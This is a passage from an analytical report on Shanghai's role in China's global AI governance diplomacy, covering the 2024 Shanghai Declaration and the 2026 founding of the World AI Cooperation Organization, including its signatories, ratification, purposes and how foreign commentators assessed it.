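On the second day, Concordia AI held a forum on the risks of advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, among the speakers. According to Concordia's summary, Chinese and foreign experts agreed that current methods could not make AI models safe, though Concordia, as an organizer, had an interest in the event's success. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, gave the opening remarks. He cited both the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration and said Shanghai would explore testing for large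 models and regulatory "sandboxes", where companies try out products under supervision. These plans were more specific than anything in the Shanghai Declaration's section on safety.

Critics focused mainly on the declaration and the diplomacy around it. In *China's ambitions for global AI governance*, Roberts (2024) found the text short, vague and of little significance on its own. Roberts, a researcher at Oxford and the Royal United Services Institute in London, saw it as part of Beijing's effort to catch up. Western governments had led most of the earlier work on AI principles, sometimes intending to exclude China, and ChatGPT had then surprised Chinese officials. He also thought China's talk of inclusiveness did not match its conduct, since it mostly sought partners against Western dominance and had refused to sign an agreement at the AI summit in Seoul that May. China's signature at Bletchley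 is evidence against this last criticism, though Sheehan observed that China had reason to sign simply to stay in the talks.

*China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a background brief from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, likewise groups the declaration with the Initiative as texts that China launched through its own platforms. Chinese writers describe it similarly. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024), by a Fudan University professor, presents the declaration as a way to extend and carry out the Initiative. Cai also credits it with "concrete strategies" for cooperation, but the declaration sets no dates, commits no money and names no responsible body, which supports Roberts on that point.

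The two readings can both be true, since a government can stage an event for its image and still let scientists speak frankly there. Sheehan holds something like both. In an interview that Colville (2024) published as *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, he said the organizers had clearly wanted to tell foreigners that China was open again after the pandemic, responsible with AI, and ahead in some areas. What the hosts did afterwards is a better test, and the early evidence for Shanghai was thin. The city set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance that same July, but by early 2025 Concordia AI had found no further news of its activity.

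## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its seat in Shanghai

States join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by treaty, whereas no state signed the Shanghai Declaration. Because a treaty organization needs members, staff and a building, WAICO shows more clearly than the declaration what Beijing decides and what Shanghai provides.

### From proposal to signing

When Li Qiang announced the proposal on 26 July 2025, Shanghai was only under "preliminary consideration" as the seat, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University. That year's conference drew more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions, and its hosts released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Wang and Jiang, two research assistants at the Fudan center, write that global AI governance began to shift from principles toward institutions, training and projects with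 that plan.

Xi promoted the proposed organization at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, but no country formally announced its membership before the signing, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Reuters.

The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, two days after Gong's meeting on the final preparations for the conference. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) mentions no city official. The next day Xi opened the conference in person for the first time.

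### Who joined and who stayed out

The ministry's account names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as foreign signatories. TV BRICS, a broadcaster for the BRICS countries, and Caixin Global (2026) add others. A Reuters report in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names six countries and counts another 10 in Africa and 12 in Asia. These total 28, so the Asian figure presumably leaves out China. Together, these accounts identify 19 of the 29 signatories. CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, named eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July.

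| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and three others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia, South Africa and seven others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

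By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so one more country had joined in the meantime.

The regional count rules out the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. India, Japan and South Korea do not appear on any of these lists, and reporters would probably have mentioned them if they had joined. The American absence matters most because the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with about 15 percent for China, according to estimates by the UN's scientific panel on AI. WAICO's other members share the remaining 10 percent or so with the rest of the world, including Europe and Japan.

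Washington's reasons had little to do with Shanghai. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told an AI summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (The Korea Times, 2026).

### Signed but not yet running

The Standing Committee of China's national legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the decision published by Xinhua. China was the first country to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported from Brazil, a founding member. Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Sputnik (2026). This suggests that China keeps the formal record of which countries have accepted the treaty.

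The organization was still at the planning stage. Xinhua reported that on 9 November Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, spoke of a preparatory process and promised to turn WAICO into a working body. He gave no date for the treaty's entry into force and did not mention a secretary-general, staff or a budget. Economic Daily (2026), a state newspaper, nevertheless praised the ratification as the fastest possible response to a problem that could not wait. Four months from signature to ratification is quick for a treaty, but ratification was the easy part for the Chinese government, which had proposed the organization.

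### What the organization is for

The agreement covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Three days after the signing, CCTV described the organization's planned work. Its priority is capacity building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. WAICO is also meant to match countries that have AI technology with countries that want it, promote "AI+" programs and encourage shared open-source projects. It would also defend the UN Charter, help carry out the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 UN agreement) and promote a "fair and reasonable" system for governing AI.

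The readout of Gong's 27 July meeting used the same phrase eight days after the CCTV report. Its one clause on global AI governance may therefore refer to WAICO without naming it.

WAICO is independent of the UN, so its members can set its agenda and spending without going through the General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a vote. CCTV also reported assurances from unnamed officials that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary restrictions on any country's AI development. The first assurance addresses some governments' fear of having to choose between Beijing and Washington. The second makes it unlikely that WAICO will ever regulate its members' AI companies.

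### The 2026 statement and Xi's pledges

The conference also ended with a general text on AI governance, as it had in 2024. This time the hosts called it a chair's statement, which is a summary by the chair that nobody else has to sign. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the English text, which has fifteen numbered points.

The first six are about innovation, industry, open source, data, energy and jobs. One of them contains the same phrase on traditional, emerging and future industries as Gong's 27 July readout, so even that apparent local addition matched wording the hosts of a national event had just used.

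The safety section is stronger than the one in the Shanghai Declaration. It restores the Initiative's demand that AI always remain under human control, but assigns the duty to an unspecified "we" instead of developers. Elsewhere, the statement says leading AI developers should proceed with prudence, build guardrails into large language models and guard against systemic risks, because the most advanced systems could threaten banking, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It says AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should have clear limits on what they may decide, and people should be able to trace what they did. The statement also calls for global crisis management against terrorists and criminals who use AI.

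These passages address frontier AI much more directly than anything the conference issued in 2024. They still contain no tests, thresholds or inspections, and they assign none of this work to WAICO.

The hosts called for carrying out the 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity building, which China had sponsored, and for basing cooperation in this area on what developing countries need. They also described the UN's role as central and backed its two new AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had met for the first time in Geneva ten days earlier.

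Xi's speech added concrete offers. According to Caixin Global's summary, which the site labels as AI-generated, he promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centers with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, and the use of Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system, in 30 countries. A thousand training places a year is modest for the whole developing world, but others can check that figure, and the Shanghai Declaration offered none that they could.

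### What Shanghai gives and gains

The foreign ministry did not explain the choice of Shanghai in its account of the signing. Knews, a Shanghai news outlet, asked Gu Jie, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, about the choice. Gu pointed to the city's strong AI industry and international connections, and argued that AI rules need testing in real settings such as hospitals and factories, which Shanghai has in large numbers. Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou also have strong AI industries, but Shanghai already had the annual conference and a decade's experience hosting the New Development Bank, the lender founded by the BRICS countries.

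Shanghai again helped organize the conference in 2026, alongside five national bodies. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations attended. The 1,568 experts included 432 speakers from abroad and 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal.

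Shanghai's universities contribute research and contacts. At a Fudan forum during the conference, the university released an index that rates AI governance from the perspective of the Global South (developing countries broadly) and started a program for visiting scholars from those countries, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*. A vice-president of Fudan said the reports would present the positions of China and the Global South. The Fudan center is therefore useful for explaining China's policy to foreigners, but it is unlikely to judge WAICO impartially. The city also houses the China-BRICS AI center.

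In return, Shanghai gets its name on a treaty, more foreign officials at its fair and, if WAICO starts work, a resident staff of diplomats and experts. It can also hope for business deals, which the title of the city's own report on the conference mentions before "global ties". The plan for WAICO to match AI suppliers with buyers would suit local companies well, because it would bring officials from developing countries to the city where those companies show their products each July. Shanghai could gain all of this without having its own view on how the world should govern AI.

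### How observers abroad read it

Most foreign commentary on WAICO is about China. In 2025, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, called the proposal a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules and cited Li's warning about an AI "monopoly". A year later, analysts cited in the Reuters report described WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. An Asian diplomat told the agency that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and was gaining ground in Southeast Asia through capacity building. The signatures support the diplomat's point, since Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia signed on the first day and Brunei and Vietnam two weeks later.

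*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution in Washington, gives the most skeptical assessment. It summarizes a closed discussion held a week after the signing, at which speakers called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. As evidence, they said that few high-level officials had signed and that no Western and few African countries had taken part. The claim about Africa is wrong on Reuters's figures, since ten of the 29 first signatories were African and three more African countries soon followed. The complaint about commitments is stronger. Even a friendly guest, the Cambodian prime minister Hun Manet, asked in his conference speech for practical results, such as access to advanced models and computing power. Because the discussion was anonymous, we can't know how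 many participants shared the harsher view.

Tanner and colleagues also see an ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance, which raises the question of rivalry with the UN. Chinese officials reply that WAICO follows the UN Charter and will support the UN's work. Guterres seemed to accept this. He called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but added that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO still overlaps somewhat with the UN, which has its own network for AI capacity building, joined by China, and will soon propose an AI development fund, according to Guterres. The UN's Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. If governments let it lapse, WAICO could become the main permanent forum for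 many developing countries without opposing the UN.

Capacity building is a good way to attract governments. In the written consultations before the Geneva meeting, they were the only group that ranked it first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

WAICO members have so far been able to work with both China and the United States, as China promised they could. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Brazil was a partner country at that summer's G7 summit. Some participants in the Brookings discussion feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together divide the world into two camps, and the membership of Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and Iran can make WAICO look like a Chinese-led bloc. Whether members can keep working with both sides depends as much on the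 United States as on China.

WAICO's plans also leave room for suspicion that it will promote Chinese technology. At the Geneva meeting, Beijing presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, and Guterres praised China's open-source work in Shanghai. A free model can help a poor country and still tie it to Chinese software and suppliers. According to the Brookings summary, China has done more for capacity building by releasing models than through diplomacy, which would give WAICO a supporting role.

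WAICO's program is weakest on severe risks. The organization's purposes include steering AI in a safe direction, and *Development under control*, from Belarus's SB News, describes it as a welcome step toward controlling AI for human safety. But the priorities reported by CCTV don't include safety research, model testing or emergency plans. Participants in the Brookings discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers were starting to take catastrophic risks seriously or would do so only once they saw evidence of human-level AI. The chair's statement suggests that at least its drafters had started to take them seriously, but WAICO's members have not agreed to anything comparable.

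Supportive governments had their own reasons for welcoming the organization, including the chance to host one of its offices. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution for global AI and offered to host its Central Asian office.

Foreign observers rarely discuss Shanghai as more than a location. A statement on the website of the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) has a section headed "Shanghai: China's initiative for global AI cooperation", which uses the city's name to refer to the national program. Tanner and colleagues list the Shanghai government as a co-organizer of the conference but do not discuss its influence on WAICO. Neither they nor TNW mentions Gong.
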